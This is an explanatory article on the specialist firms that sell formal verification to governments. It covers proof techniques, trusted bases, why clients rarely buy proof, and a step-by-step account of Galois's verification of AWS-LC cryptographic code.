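# Formal-verification contractors and the assurance of AI and safety-critical software for governments

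## What formal verification establishes

Governments pay a small group of specialist firms to prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires. The firms long worked mostly on small critical programs, such as flight controls and cryptographic code. Their clients now also fund work on using artificial intelligence to write the proofs and on proving properties of AI systems.

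Formal methods are mathematically based ways of specifying, building and checking software and hardware. Formal verification is the part of the field that proves that a program or model satisfies a stated specification for every input and state that the model covers. Testing shows only how the program behaved on the inputs tried. *Formal Methods Examples*, a web page of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), credits formal methods with eliminating "virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities". How far that holds for a particular program depends on what its engineers proved and how they modelled the machine that runs it.

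### Specifications, proofs and the tools that check them

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. For a single function, it usually consists of a precondition, which limits the inputs a caller may supply, and a postcondition, which defines what must then be true of the result. Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language and proof tool of the same name, presents a theorem of this kind for a version of the compression library zlib. For any data no longer than a chosen limit, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original data. The size limit is the precondition, so the theorem gives no guarantee about longer data.

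A proof is a finite chain of steps from assumptions to a claim, each justified by a fixed rule of logic. People write proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, where a small program (called the kernel in Lean) checks every step. An SMT solver needs less human help because it automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, bits and arrays can be satisfied. To prove a claim, an engineer uses the solver to search for values that would make the claim false. If no such values exist, the claim holds.

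The survey *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* illustrates how these solvers work with the formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The solver first ignores the arithmetic and treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated statements that can each be true or false. It finds that the logic is satisfied if the first is false and the second is true. An arithmetic component then rejects that assignment, because no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds the conflict to the formula as a new rule. The solver finds no other assignment that works, so the formula has no solution.

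Finding a proof can take enormous effort, while checking one takes little effort and is repeatable. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024), a talk by a principal scientist at the contract research firm Galois, describes almost all proof tools as an untrusted guesser attached to a trusted checker. The guesser may be a graduate student, a heuristic or a language model. A bad guess wastes time, but as long as the checker works, it will not accept a false claim as proved.

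### A worked example: the midpoint of two numbers

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. For a range from position a to position b, the obvious formula for the middle is (a + b)/2. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that this formula was wrong in a program that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bloch had used the same formula in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

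The formula fails when a + b is too large for the integer type that stores it. A 32-bit signed integer runs from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1. The formula works on small values, so a test suite made of small values passes. At a = b = 2^30, the sum is 2^31, one more than the largest number that fits. In Java the sum wraps round to −2^31, and halving it gives −2^30, which is not a valid list position. The error occurs only with lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which hardly anyone had in the 1980s.

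A specification for the midpoint m can be short:

- Precondition: 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 2^31 − 1
- Postcondition: a ≤ m ≤ b

The original formula fails it, since −2^30 is less than a. The repaired formula, m = a + (b − a)/2, satisfies it for every permitted input, and the proof follows the order in which the machine computes:

1. Let d = b − a. Because 0 ≤ a ≤ b, d lies between 0 and b, so the subtraction cannot overflow.
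2. Let q be d/2, rounded down as integer division does for numbers that are not negative. Then 0 ≤ q ≤ d.
3. Adding a throughout gives a ≤ a + q ≤ a + d = b. Since b is at most 2^31 − 1, the final addition cannot overflow either, and m lies between a and b.

There are about 2.3 × 10^18 permitted pairs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take some 73 years. The proof applies only when its precondition holds, so it doesn't cover calls with a negative a. For example, if a = −2^31 and b = 2^31 − 1, the subtraction in the first step overflows.

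An SMT solver can do the same work unaided if the engineer chooses the right arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, it returns a = b = 2^30 as a counterexample to the old formula, and the documentation of SBV, a verification tool built on such solvers, shows the tool reporting the overflow. With unbounded integers, the solver would find no error, because the formula is correct for them. Bentley had described the line as computing the average of the two positions, rounded down, but on the machine this is false when the sum overflows.

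Bloch concluded that a program must be tested even after it has been proved correct. A proof over 32-bit numbers would have caught this bug, so the fault lay more in the model Bentley used than in proof as such. But the choice of model is easy to get wrong. In 2008 Bloch had to correct the C repair suggested in his own post, because it added two signed numbers and the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined.

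The postcondition a ≤ m ≤ b is weak, because even a function that always returns a satisfies it. A binary search built on that function would still find its entry, but it would move through the list one position at a time. Requiring m to equal the true average, rounded down, excludes that function, and the repaired formula also meets this stricter requirement.

### Three families of technique

Stronger guarantees usually take more work (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, *Formal Methods*, 2020). Practitioners commonly sort verification techniques into three families by this trade-off. In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how formal methods could produce evidence for aircraft certification. The resulting *DO-333 Case Studies* applied a technique from each family to the same example, a dual-channel flight guidance system.

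**Automated program analysis** searches a whole code base for one category of error. A well-known example is Facebook's Infer, which looks for memory errors and other common bugs in mobile apps. According to Dodds, such tools handle millions of lines and ordinary engineers can run them, but they check very limited properties, miss some real errors and report some false ones. Aviation guidance is stricter. As AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains, a formal analysis must be sound, which means that it never reports that a property holds when it does not.

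Abstract interpretation, the technique behind the Astrée tool that engineers used on portions of aircraft code, can meet that standard by replacing exact values with ranges certain to contain them. However, it can raise false alarms, as the midpoint calculation shows. Suppose an analyser records only that a and b each lie between 0 and 2^31 − 1. It correctly flags a + b as a possible overflow, but it also flags the repaired formula, a + (b − a)/2, because (b − a)/2 could be as large as 2^30 − 1 and a could be at its maximum. These cannot both happen at once, since a ≤ b, but separate ranges do not preserve that fact. Somebody must then dismiss the alarm by hand or run a more precise analysis.

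**Model checking** explores every state of a finite model, and the skill lies in making that model small. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes a program that takes a lock inside a loop while a counter grows without limit, so the number of possible states is unbounded. To check whether the program always holds the lock when it leaves the loop, the tool only needs to know whether the counter still equals its earlier value. A single true-or-false variable can record this, which lets the tool check every case. Dodds groups model checking with the practice of encoding a whole arithmetic circuit or cryptographic routine as one formula for an SMT solver. The method is automatic and exhaustive, but it works only on things that are small or that engineers can reduce to small models.

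**Interactive theorem proving** has the widest reach. Experts build a proof step by step in a proof assistant, and can establish deep properties of an operating-system kernel or a cryptographic library. Dodds says the cost per line is extremely high and that changes to the verified system are equally expensive. Microsoft's estimate for verifying its hypervisor, a layer of 100,000 lines that runs beneath operating systems, was about 60 programmer-years. That project used an automated, SMT-based tool, which shows that the families of methods overlap and that deep properties are expensive to prove even with automation.

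Verification may no longer take this much effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers working with AI agents took 102 days to go from an idea to a theorem about all of xv6, a teaching kernel. The two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, because xv6 is far smaller than the hypervisor and the 102 days are elapsed time, not programmer-years.

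### What a proof leaves out

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to establish what it is meant to, including the specification, the proof checker, the hardware model and the assumptions. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its behaviour, and its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank inventory of its trusted base. They assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the machine in a sound state, that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave properly, and that the hardware matches its formal model. The proofs therefore don't cover a system with a faulty chip or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The developers regard the list as a gain because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of many thousands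 of lines of code.

The specification comes first among these items because, as seL4's developers put it, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The specification can also be narrower than a buyer supposes. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a method that takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to a software library. This removes the need to write a separate specification, but the proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, and other programs may call the library differently.

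Side channels are physical or timing effects, such as how long a computation takes, that can reveal secrets. A program can return the right answer every time and still leak its key this way. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves that cryptographic code computes what the standards require, but places leakage out of scope. The usual models omit leakage, though researchers can extend them to cover it. *Granite* (2026) includes a processor's permitted leakage in its formal contract and proves that the circuit design obeys that contract. The contract, about 700 lines long, then becomes part of the trusted base.

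A proof about source code does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its proofs cover source programs, while an unverified compiler produces the code that runs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) deliberately accepts the same risk with the Clang compiler in seeking high assurance at modest cost. The seL4 developers remove most of this risk on some processors by checking the compiled binary against the C code. Hardware models can also be wrong. The xv6 work found a bug in the RISC-V processor model that its own theorems relied on.

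A proof also depends on the software that checks it. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about a proof to worry about its assumptions first, and the record mostly supports them, but checkers can fail too. According to an advisory on Openwall (2026), a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic, was published on 25 July 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did Nanoda, a checker written independently to guard against such bugs. A programmer traced the fault three days later. A second checker evidently helps less when both can fail on the same input.

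kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an automated attack on a verified version of zlib. Over 105 million runs, the application code produced no memory errors. The attack found two bugs elsewhere. One was a way to make the program fail that no specification had ruled out, and the other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. This is good evidence that the proofs hold for what they cover, and it suggests that an attacker would look next at unspecified behavior and the runtime.

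### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

The terms *verification* and *validation* appear throughout government contracts. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils its specified requirements. Tests and inspections can supply such evidence, so formal verification is only one kind of verification. NIST's validation entry concerns the requirements for a specific intended use. In the midpoint example, the three-step proof verifies that the formula satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b. Validation means checking whether that condition is what a binary search needs. The condition alone is not enough, because a function that always returns a satisfies it without halving the search range. Usage varies, however, and the same glossary includes a systems-engineering definition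 of validation as checking against specified requirements, which is close to its definition of verification.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a required property. NIST's glossary ties this confidence to a claim, so calling a system "assured" means little without naming the property. A proof can provide much of this evidence, but its trusted base needs other kinds, such as expert review of the specification and tests on the actual hardware.

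Certification adds a third party who, according to NIST's *Certification* entry, gives written assurance that a product conforms to specific requirements. For an aircraft, that party is a regulator. Aviation authorities accept formal methods as part of their mandatory procedure, but a certifier who relies on a proof also relies on the tool that produced it. Because formal-methods tools had rarely gone through the tool-approval process, NASA paid Kestrel Technology, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies as subcontractors, to take two of them through simulated approvals between 2014 and 2016.

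## Contract research firms and when clients buy proof

Kestrel Technology, which led the simulated tool approvals for NASA, is a contract research firm. Its main income comes from research and engineering commissioned by government or industry clients. These clients mostly buy skilled people's time, and the result may be a study, a prototype, a tool or a proof. Dodds calls his employer, Galois, an "R&D temp agency".

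### The firms and their neighbours

Several other kinds of organisation do related work, and a government may use more than one of them on the same system. A prime contractor builds and delivers the whole system, such as an aircraft. A tool vendor sells licences and support for a product that the customer's own engineers run. An accredited test laboratory examines a product and reports whether it conforms to a published standard. A government-sponsored research centre, such as Sandia National Laboratories in the US, works for its sponsoring agency over many years and generally may not bid against private firms. AI model evaluators, such as METR, use tests rather than proofs to find out what trained models can do and how they behave.

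SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, earns its money much as Galois does but works in many more fields. In the mid-1990s its researchers worked with Collins, then a division of Rockwell, on the AAMP5, a processor for aircraft electronics. They used PVS, SRI's proof assistant, to check part of the processor's microcode, the low-level program built into the chip. Collins, now Collins Aerospace, is a large supplier of aircraft systems with its own research group. When it was called Rockwell Collins, it worked with Boeing on the flight-guidance case studies for NASA.

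FAST Labs is the research arm of BAE Systems, a prime contractor. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes FAST Labs' work on PROVERS, a DARPA programme that aims to fit formal tools into ordinary engineering. The team tried such tools on BAE's own electronic-warfare software and asked the engineers who maintain it what they would be willing to use.

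AdaCore is a vendor of tools for SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language designed so that engineers can prove properties of their programs. Nvidia has used SPARK for security-critical firmware. Vendors also take research contracts, as Wash100's *DARPA Awards GrammaTech $7.6M for Safety and Certification Research* shows, so the line between them and research firms is not sharp.

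Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, trace SPARK to a team at Southampton University. The team's company later became part of Praxis, a software firm that Thomas and David Bean founded in 1983. Praxis built whole systems from formal specifications. Its largest documented job was CDIS, an information system for the air traffic controllers who handle aircraft for London's five airports. Altran took over the firm's critical-systems division, and Capgemini bought Altran in 2020.

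In Australia, the Trustworthy Systems group created seL4 inside a national research organisation. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) puts the original proof at 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line. The group has since moved to the University of New South Wales, and some of its leading members founded the company Proofcraft in 2021. Proofcraft does paid work on the seL4 proofs and has extended the kernel's correctness proof to 64-bit Arm processors.

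Venture capital has recently funded a different type of firm. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Axiom Math, a year-old company with about 20 employees, had reached a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its investors are betting on an AI product that will verify code automatically. A contract research firm can grow only by hiring more experts or by turning its research into something it can sell repeatedly.

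### Galois as an example

John Launchbury founded Galois in 1999. Kiniry (2024), in *Scaling Formal Methods in the Field at Galois*, recalls that for years the firm had one client, which was interested in Cryptol, a language for specifying cryptographic algorithms. When research funding became scarce in the 2000s, Galois looked for other clients. In 2013 it had around 40 employees and one office. It bought another research firm, Adventium Labs, in 2022, and had four offices by late 2024.

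Dodds put Galois's headcount at 110 in December 2024. Kiniry's slides from a month earlier listed more than 120 in one place and more than 100 in another. The jobs directory Built In lists 157 employees without a date, and Galois's own profile had no number in August 2026. The late 2024 figures are the safest to use.

Of the 13 Galois clients that Kiniry names, 12 are US government bodies, including DARPA, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the other is Amazon Web Services (AWS). Contracts can be large for a firm of this size. One DARPA award was worth $12.6 million, according to Dayton Daily News' *Dayton’s Galois wins substantial DARPA software contract*. Galois therefore depends heavily on what a few agencies decide to fund.

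Employees own all of Galois through a retirement plan that the company funds. The plan began buying the shares of Launchbury and other holders in 2013 and bought the last of them in June 2023 (Galois, 2023). Employees who leave receive cash for their stake. The firm has no conventional managers, and research engineers choose which projects to join.

Kiniry describes nearly all of this business as "butts-in-seats" research and development. Galois can supply about 50 person-years of formal-methods work a year across several dozen projects, or one or two people per project. It was turning work down in 2024. To reach further than its own staff can, the firm trains clients' engineers, publishes tools, licenses components and starts separate companies. Galois keeps a large stake in each of these companies, so its employees gain if one succeeds. Together, Galois and these companies had close to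 300 people.

### What the firms sell

A proof is only one item in the catalogue. Galois' *Where Do I Put the Formal Methods?* and the company's *2025 Year in Review* cover most of the range:

| Service | What the client receives | Galois example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A check that reruns whenever the code changes | s2n-tls, a cryptographic library at AWS |
| Analysis tools | Software that looks for bugs or checks properties | GREASE, which examines compiled programs |
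| Secure parsers | Code that reads incoming data and rejects malformed input | SafeDocs, a DARPA project |
| Translation of old code | The same program in a newer language | C2Rust, which turns C into Rust |
| Cryptographic engineering | Designs for encryption software or chips | A verified chip built to resist side-channel attacks |
| Security review | An expert analysis of an existing design | The Tendermint blockchain protocol |
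| Design models | A mathematical model for testing changes before building | Swapping a component on a SuperVolo drone |

These descriptions are advertising, and the guarantees behind them vary a good deal. Galois says on its page that its verified parsers let no data enter "until proven safe", but a parser only checks that a message has the right format, so a harmful command in the right format will still pass. C2Rust preserves what the C program did, and much of its output is Rust with the language's memory checks switched off. Engineers must do further work after the translation to remove old memory errors.

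Some formats are hard to define formally. Dodds describes an attempt at Galois to write a formal definition of PDF. Although the team tested the definition on millions of cases and worked closely with the PDF Association, it still differed from what real PDF readers accept, and the team could not use it to determine which differences between readers were bugs. A parser built from such a definition could be provably correct and still reject files that offices open every day.

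### How many people can do the work

Dodds estimated that US industry employs fewer than 1,000 engineers who focus on proof, but he called the figure a low-confidence guess. His indirect evidence is that Galois, with 60 to 70 technical staff, counts as a big employer in the field, that the main conferences draw hundreds of people, mostly academics, and that the pool grows slowly because many of the engineers have PhDs. He named AWS as the biggest or most public team and also listed Meta, chip makers such as Intel, and blockchain companies.

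Kleppmann's estimate is even lower. His "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs like seL4's. Both numbers could be right, because Dodds gave an upper limit and may be counting engineers who rely on more automated tools. Neither estimate comes from a census, but both men work close to the field, so the true number of US specialists is probably not many times larger.

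Reading a formal specification takes much less training than writing one. At Praxis, a day of discrete mathematics and a four-day course were enough for computer science graduates to start reading specifications. Jones and Thomas report that learning to write them well took time on a project with access to experienced colleagues. A government can fund courses quickly, but increasing the number of experienced people who can guide trainees takes longer. Defence work narrows the pool further. Kiniry says that new staff at Galois now need a security clearance.

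### Why most clients say no

Dodds spent years on sales calls for Galois, and most of them ended without a project. He explains why in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, published in 2025. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Clients weigh the whole cost of a project against its whole benefit.
2. Theorem-proving projects deliver most of their benefit late.
3. Many developers have already priced in bugs, so they would pay little for fewer of them.
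4. Cheaper methods usually offer better value and should come first.
5. So most possible formal-methods projects are not worth buying.

The Pentagon's research office gives a different explanation. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) lists a shortage of trained people, missing policy guidance, the difficulty of fitting the tools into a development team's work, and a "misconception" that formal methods cost too much and take too long. If Shull is right, many clients are turning down projects that would be worth the money.

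### Whole cost against whole benefit

Dodds counts anything the client must give up as a cost, including staff time and disruption. Benefits include security, sales and peace of mind. He admits that the premise sounds almost trivial. It is also hard to refute with definitions this broad, because any refusal can be read as a sign that the costs were too high. Training and integration, two of Shull's obstacles, are costs under Dodds's definition. The real disagreement is over whether clients estimate the costs and benefits correctly.

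The Pentagon's evidence on that point is still thin. Shull cites a 2025 assessment of one acquisition that found positive effects on cost, quality and schedule, but his slides give no figures, and DARPA's pilot projects will be collecting data until 2028. Galois concedes in *AI for Formal Methods* that the techniques can be prohibitively expensive for all but the most critical systems. It has some interest in saying so, since the page is about AI tools meant to lower the cost, but it would be odd for a seller to admit this if it were only a misconception.

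Even a careful client would struggle to calculate how much money early verification saves. Richards, writing from DARPA in *Formal Methods at Scale*, points out that when engineers remove a flaw early, nobody can know what it would have cost later. He puts the cost of fixing a flaw in a fielded system at 300 to 1,000 times the cost at the earliest stage of design. Li and colleagues cite a factor of 30 for software after release. The comparisons are not identical, but the figures are far enough apart that a manager can use them to justify either buying proof or doing without it.

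IBM's experience with CICS, its transaction-processing system for banks and retailers, suggests that clients don't choose methods on measured results alone. From the early 1980s until 1993, IBM worked with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS in a formal notation called Z. A joint study found that the method exposed more problems early and left fewer for later, which should have lowered costs. When several of the researchers met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the laboratory. Jones and Thomas attribute this to supporters moving to other jobs and less sympathetic managers taking over. One senior manager had replied "I hate mathematics" when told that Z was just mathematical notation.

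Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that "too expensive" is partly true but does not explain very much. The CICS case suggests the same, since cost explains why many clients never start but not, or not well, why a client would abandon a method that was working.

### Late returns

In a theorem-proving project, engineers first write definitions, then prove intermediate results, and only at the end prove the theorem the client wanted. Clients usually ask what they could get in a few months for a modest sum, and Dodds says the answer may be a set of definitions. When he proposes four times the time and eight times the money, most do not call back. Testing is easier to sell because a few tests will probably find some bugs, and more tests will find more.

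The final cost is also hard to predict. For AWS's cryptographic library, extending the proofs from a set of fixed key sizes to any key size took nearly as much work as the original proofs.

Jones and Thomas confirm that this put off customers at Praxis. But their account of CDIS shows that a specification can repay its cost before coding begins. Praxis wrote a formal specification while bidding for the contract, which produced more than 100 requests for clarification. The firm then felt safe enough to bid for a project costing more than its annual turnover and to promise free repair of major faults for five years.

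Westinghouse wrote about 100,000 lines of code for the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor without a formal specification, and the British regulator then required formal verification. The analysis lasted from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and involved more than 80 people at its peak. In a review, the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the cost largely to translating the specification documents into formal notation by hand.

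Returns therefore arrive late partly because the work starts late, which a buyer can change by asking for a specification at the outset. Wayne likewise finds it much easier to sell clients a design check than a proof of code, because a design model can expose a mistake before anyone builds the wrong system, although this does not help a client who already has a million lines of undocumented C.

### Bugs already priced in

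Dodds claims that "no one cares about correctness", by which he means that many developers are content with their current level of bugs and would rather spend money on new features or more staff. Sometimes they have designed the system to keep working when parts fail. He found this even among companies whose products fly or drive.

His main example comes from a colleague's conversation with a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems. The leader saw no value in a technology that would make the product more correct. The company believed it was already more reliable than its competitors, and it neither won nor lost sales on reliability. It did care about compliance testing, because it could not sell the product without it. Its engineers had to write millions of tests, largely by hand, which delayed releases and made the team hard to staff.

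This second-hand story about one unnamed company shows that rules had made one kind of evidence valuable to the seller and another almost worthless, though it can't show how common the attitude is. Formal methods could still have helped this client by generating test cases automatically. Richards names this as one of the few uses of formal methods that have gained ground in the defence industry, because managers can count the hours saved.

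Regulation can also discourage proof. Before NATS, the UK air traffic service, bought a later control system from Altran, Thomas attended a meeting where someone objected to giving the regulator formal proofs because it might then demand evidence that strong every time. NATS went ahead, and Altran delivered the system. Shull's complaint about missing policy fits both stories better than his complaint about perception, because the people involved seem to have understood their incentives well.

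### Cheaper methods first

Dodds finds it awkward when a client with no test suite asks whether proof is the best use of its money. Code review, ordinary testing and automatic checks on each change are cheap and effective, and many projects underuse them. Fuzzing, which tests software with generated inputs, costs somewhat more. If clients buy proof only after doing all of these, the market shrinks to a few critical components owned by very cautious and wealthy organisations. Proof can't simply replace the cheaper methods, because code review has other uses and certification rules often require particular tests.

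The BAE trial offers some support for this ordering and some reason to doubt it. Li and colleagues ran several tools on a short program with known bugs, including a possible buffer overflow. The cheapest tool, a free analyser called Cppcheck that has no formal basis, found nothing, and neither did Infer. ESBMC, a model checker, gave one warning and the Clang analyser gave three. IKOS, which uses abstract interpretation, gave 17 but missed a memory leak that Clang caught. On the full electronic-warfare codebase, however, the tools together reported more than 160,000 possible faults. Most came from IKOS, and many of the total would need human review.

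Proving properties required more from the engineers. To verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, the team had to write seven lines of annotation for the tool Frama-Clang, some of them only to show that the loop ends. The project also had no documented requirements for individual functions, so engineers would first have had to work out what to prove.

BAE's engineers had said at the start that they had little interest in tools with a new specification language, so the team left proof assistants out of its survey. The trial of the annotation tools gave the engineers good grounds for this position, although it looks like the reluctance and lack of training that Shull describes. Better training would make the annotations easier to write, but someone would still have to write and maintain them. Dodds's answer is to combine cheap and expensive methods, and Galois is helping to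 build CN, a tool for both testing and verifying C programs.

His conclusion is strongest for detailed proofs of existing commercial code at 2024 and 2025 prices. It is weaker for design models and early specifications, which can bring a return within weeks. Prices are also changing. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a language model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

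### Why a government might still pay

A company that accepts bugs as a business expense has counted only the losses it expects to bear itself. When its product fails, customers and the public may bear much of the rest. A defence ministry operates the systems it buys, sometimes for decades, so it has to deal with their failures itself. It also faces opponents who search for flaws. A bug that ordinary users would encounter once in ten years is a small commercial risk, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will.

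Officials have begun to argue in these terms. AdaCore quotes John Garstka of the Pentagon's acquisition office as saying that cyber resilience is "as important as stealth". Daigle (2025) reports in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* that DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, told a meeting of defence companies that accepting the risk of vulnerabilities "simply is no longer OK".

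The contractor may still have no reason to act. Richards explains that the US government pays to develop a military system and then lets the manufacturer sell each unit at a reasonable profit. A better design method can therefore earn the contractor a return only during development, although the government would benefit for as long as the system is in service. Companies also consider their engineering processes a competitive advantage and think changing them is a serious risk. Refusing formal methods can thus make financial sense for a contractor even when the government would gain from paying for them. Both diagnoses are then correct, and it is up to the buyer to fix the problem. DARPA has started to offer defence companies seed money to try the tools and measure the effort involved.

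Government clients do not always behave as this reasoning predicts. Kiniry, whose clients are mostly public agencies, says clients have historically valued low cost far above speed, and speed far above quality. The NSA once asked Praxis to show that formal methods were practical by building Tokeneer, an experimental system to control access to a secure area. According to Jones and Thomas, the agency found no faults in the software, and two of its interns learned to extend it. The NSA also said the team's productivity was the highest it had ever seen. Yet they report that the NSA commissioned no further projects and the demonstration sold no SPARK tools. Thomas co-founded Praxis, so this is a seller's account, but he has little reason to invent the lack of later business.

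## How a verification job is done

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of Galois's clients, publishes proofs of AWS-LC, its general-purpose cryptographic library. An outsider can use these proofs and Galois's own descriptions of the work to follow most of the job, from the first talks about scope to the checks that run on new code.

### Agreeing what to prove

A job begins with choosing a component and the threats the proof should guard against. Dodds (2022), in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, recommends self-contained parts where a flaw would do great harm, such as parsers, protocol code and cryptography. The first targets in AWS-LC were AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data and detects tampering, and SHA-384, which computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a message. AWS uses both, and both are in the NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite.

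Galois set out to prove two properties. The first was safety, meaning the code never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as writing outside its own memory. An attacker who can trigger such a write may be able to take over the machine. The second was functional correctness, meaning the code returns exactly what the specification requires. Code that encrypts wrongly might let an attacker read messages even if it never crashes. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by Boston, Breese and colleagues, excludes side channels and does not address whether AES and SHA are themselves secure.

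The team also required the proofs to cover the code that AWS runs, leave its source files unchanged, stay outside the build system and finish quickly enough to rerun whenever the code changed. These conditions made the job much harder. The code descends from OpenSSL by way of Google's BoringSSL, and its programmers had spent years making it fast without considering proof. A library designed for verification would have been easier to prove, but AWS would have given up code with more than a decade of testing and audits, along with any certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

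### From code to formula

Engineers write the specification in Galois's language Cryptol, as a short program that computes the right answer with no concern for speed, so a cryptographer can run it as well as read it. The Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), also from Galois, then compares it with the compiled code. For a single function the work goes as follows:

1. An engineer writes the reference function in Cryptol, and a script that describes how the inputs and outputs lie in memory.
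2. A compiler translates the C code into LLVM, an intermediate language. SAW recovers the instructions of any hand-written assembly from the binary.
3. SAW executes the code symbolically. It feeds in symbols such as a and b instead of numbers, and builds a formula for each output. It can finish only if every memory access is legal, so this step also establishes safety.
4. SAW converts the Cryptol function into a formula in the same way.
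5. An SMT solver looks for an input on which the two formulas differ. If none exists, the code matches the specification.

Galois usually completes the safety proof before anyone writes down what the function should compute. Boston and colleagues found that the safety proof exposes most of the technical risk, because that is when the tools are most likely to fail on unfamiliar code.

### A small case: choosing without a branch

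Cryptographic code often has to choose between two values, a and b, according to a secret bit c. An ordinary "if" can leak the bit through its timing. Programmers therefore make the choice with bit operations:

result = b XOR (mask AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The code can compute the mask as 0 − c in 32-bit arithmetic. When c = 0 the mask is zero. When c = 1 the subtraction wraps round to 2^32 − 1, which is 32 ones. The Cryptol reference function is much plainer:

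`select c a b = if c == 1 then a else b`

Symbolic execution turns the C code into the formula b XOR ((0 − c) AND (a XOR b)). The solver then looks for 32-bit values of a and b, with c equal to 0 or 1, that make this formula differ from the reference function. Two cases show by hand that there are none:

- **c = 0.** The mask is all zeros, so the AND gives zero. The result is b XOR 0, which is b.
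- **c = 1.** The mask is all ones, so the AND leaves a XOR b unchanged. The result is b XOR (a XOR b). The two copies of b cancel, which leaves a.

With four bits, suppose a = 1100 and b = 1010. Then a XOR b is 0110, and b XOR 0110 is 1100, which is a again. The operations act on each bit separately, so the same argument holds at any width. There are 2 × 2^64 permitted inputs, far too many to test, but a solver can check a formula this small almost instantly.

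The proof covers only calls that meet the precondition on c. If a caller violates it by passing c = 2, the mask is 31 ones followed by a zero, and the result combines the upper 31 bits of a with the last bit of b.

The theorem also does not cover timing. It establishes that the masked version and the ordinary "if" return the same values, so an optimising compiler is allowed to replace the masked version with the "if". That would bring back the leak, and the proof would still pass. AWS-LC has a function, `value_barrier_w`, that returns its input unchanged and so has no effect in the functional proof. According to AWS, it exists mainly to stop the Clang compiler from making optimisations that would harm constant-time code.

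### When the solver needs help

The real code is harder to verify. One step of SHA-384, called Sigma0, rotates three copies of a 64-bit word x right by 28, 34 and 39 places and combines them with XOR. The assembly code in AWS-LC instead rotates x right by 5, XORs the result with x, rotates that by 6, XORs it with x again, and finally rotates by 28. The two calculations give the same result because successive rotations add up. The first copy of x moves 5 + 6 + 28 = 39 places, the second 6 + 28 = 34, and the third 28.

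A solver can confirm this fact when an engineer presents it separately, but within the full SHA-384 formula it does not isolate it, and the search becomes too large. Galois therefore proved the equality once and had SAW replace the long form with the name S0 wherever it occurred. The solver could then ignore how S0 is computed and rely only on the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. The main SHA routine needed 30 such replacement rules. Choosing them was one of the hardest parts of the job, because a replacement can also hide a detail that the rest of the proof needs.

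Verifying the two algorithms took about nine person-months over six calendar months, including some work on the tools. To understand the result, a reviewer has to read 435 lines of functional specification and 168 lines describing eight interface functions. SAW checks the other 1,286 lines of proof script, so nobody has to trust them.

But the reviewer does have to trust SAW. Dodds's description of an untrusted guesser paired with a small trusted checker fits this tool poorly, because SAW, its models of programming languages and its solvers must all be trusted. Boston and colleagues think an accidental false proof is improbable, but they concede that bugs in most such tools would let someone construct a false proof that looked right, so trusting the code requires trusting the team. A government that buys such a proof from a contractor it doesn't know has reason to want a second review that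 covers more than the final "verified" result.

### Reusing proofs and rerunning them

AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 are too large for SAW to execute symbolically in one piece, so the engineers start with functions that call no others. Once SAW has proved that a function matches its Cryptol specification, it uses the specification, which is usually much simpler, in place of the function when verifying larger functions that call it. The engineers repeat this until they reach the functions that applications call. The same substitution connects proofs about C code to proofs about assembly. It also lets engineers assume the behaviour of unverified code, as they did in the 2021 proofs for the two functions that allocate and free memory.

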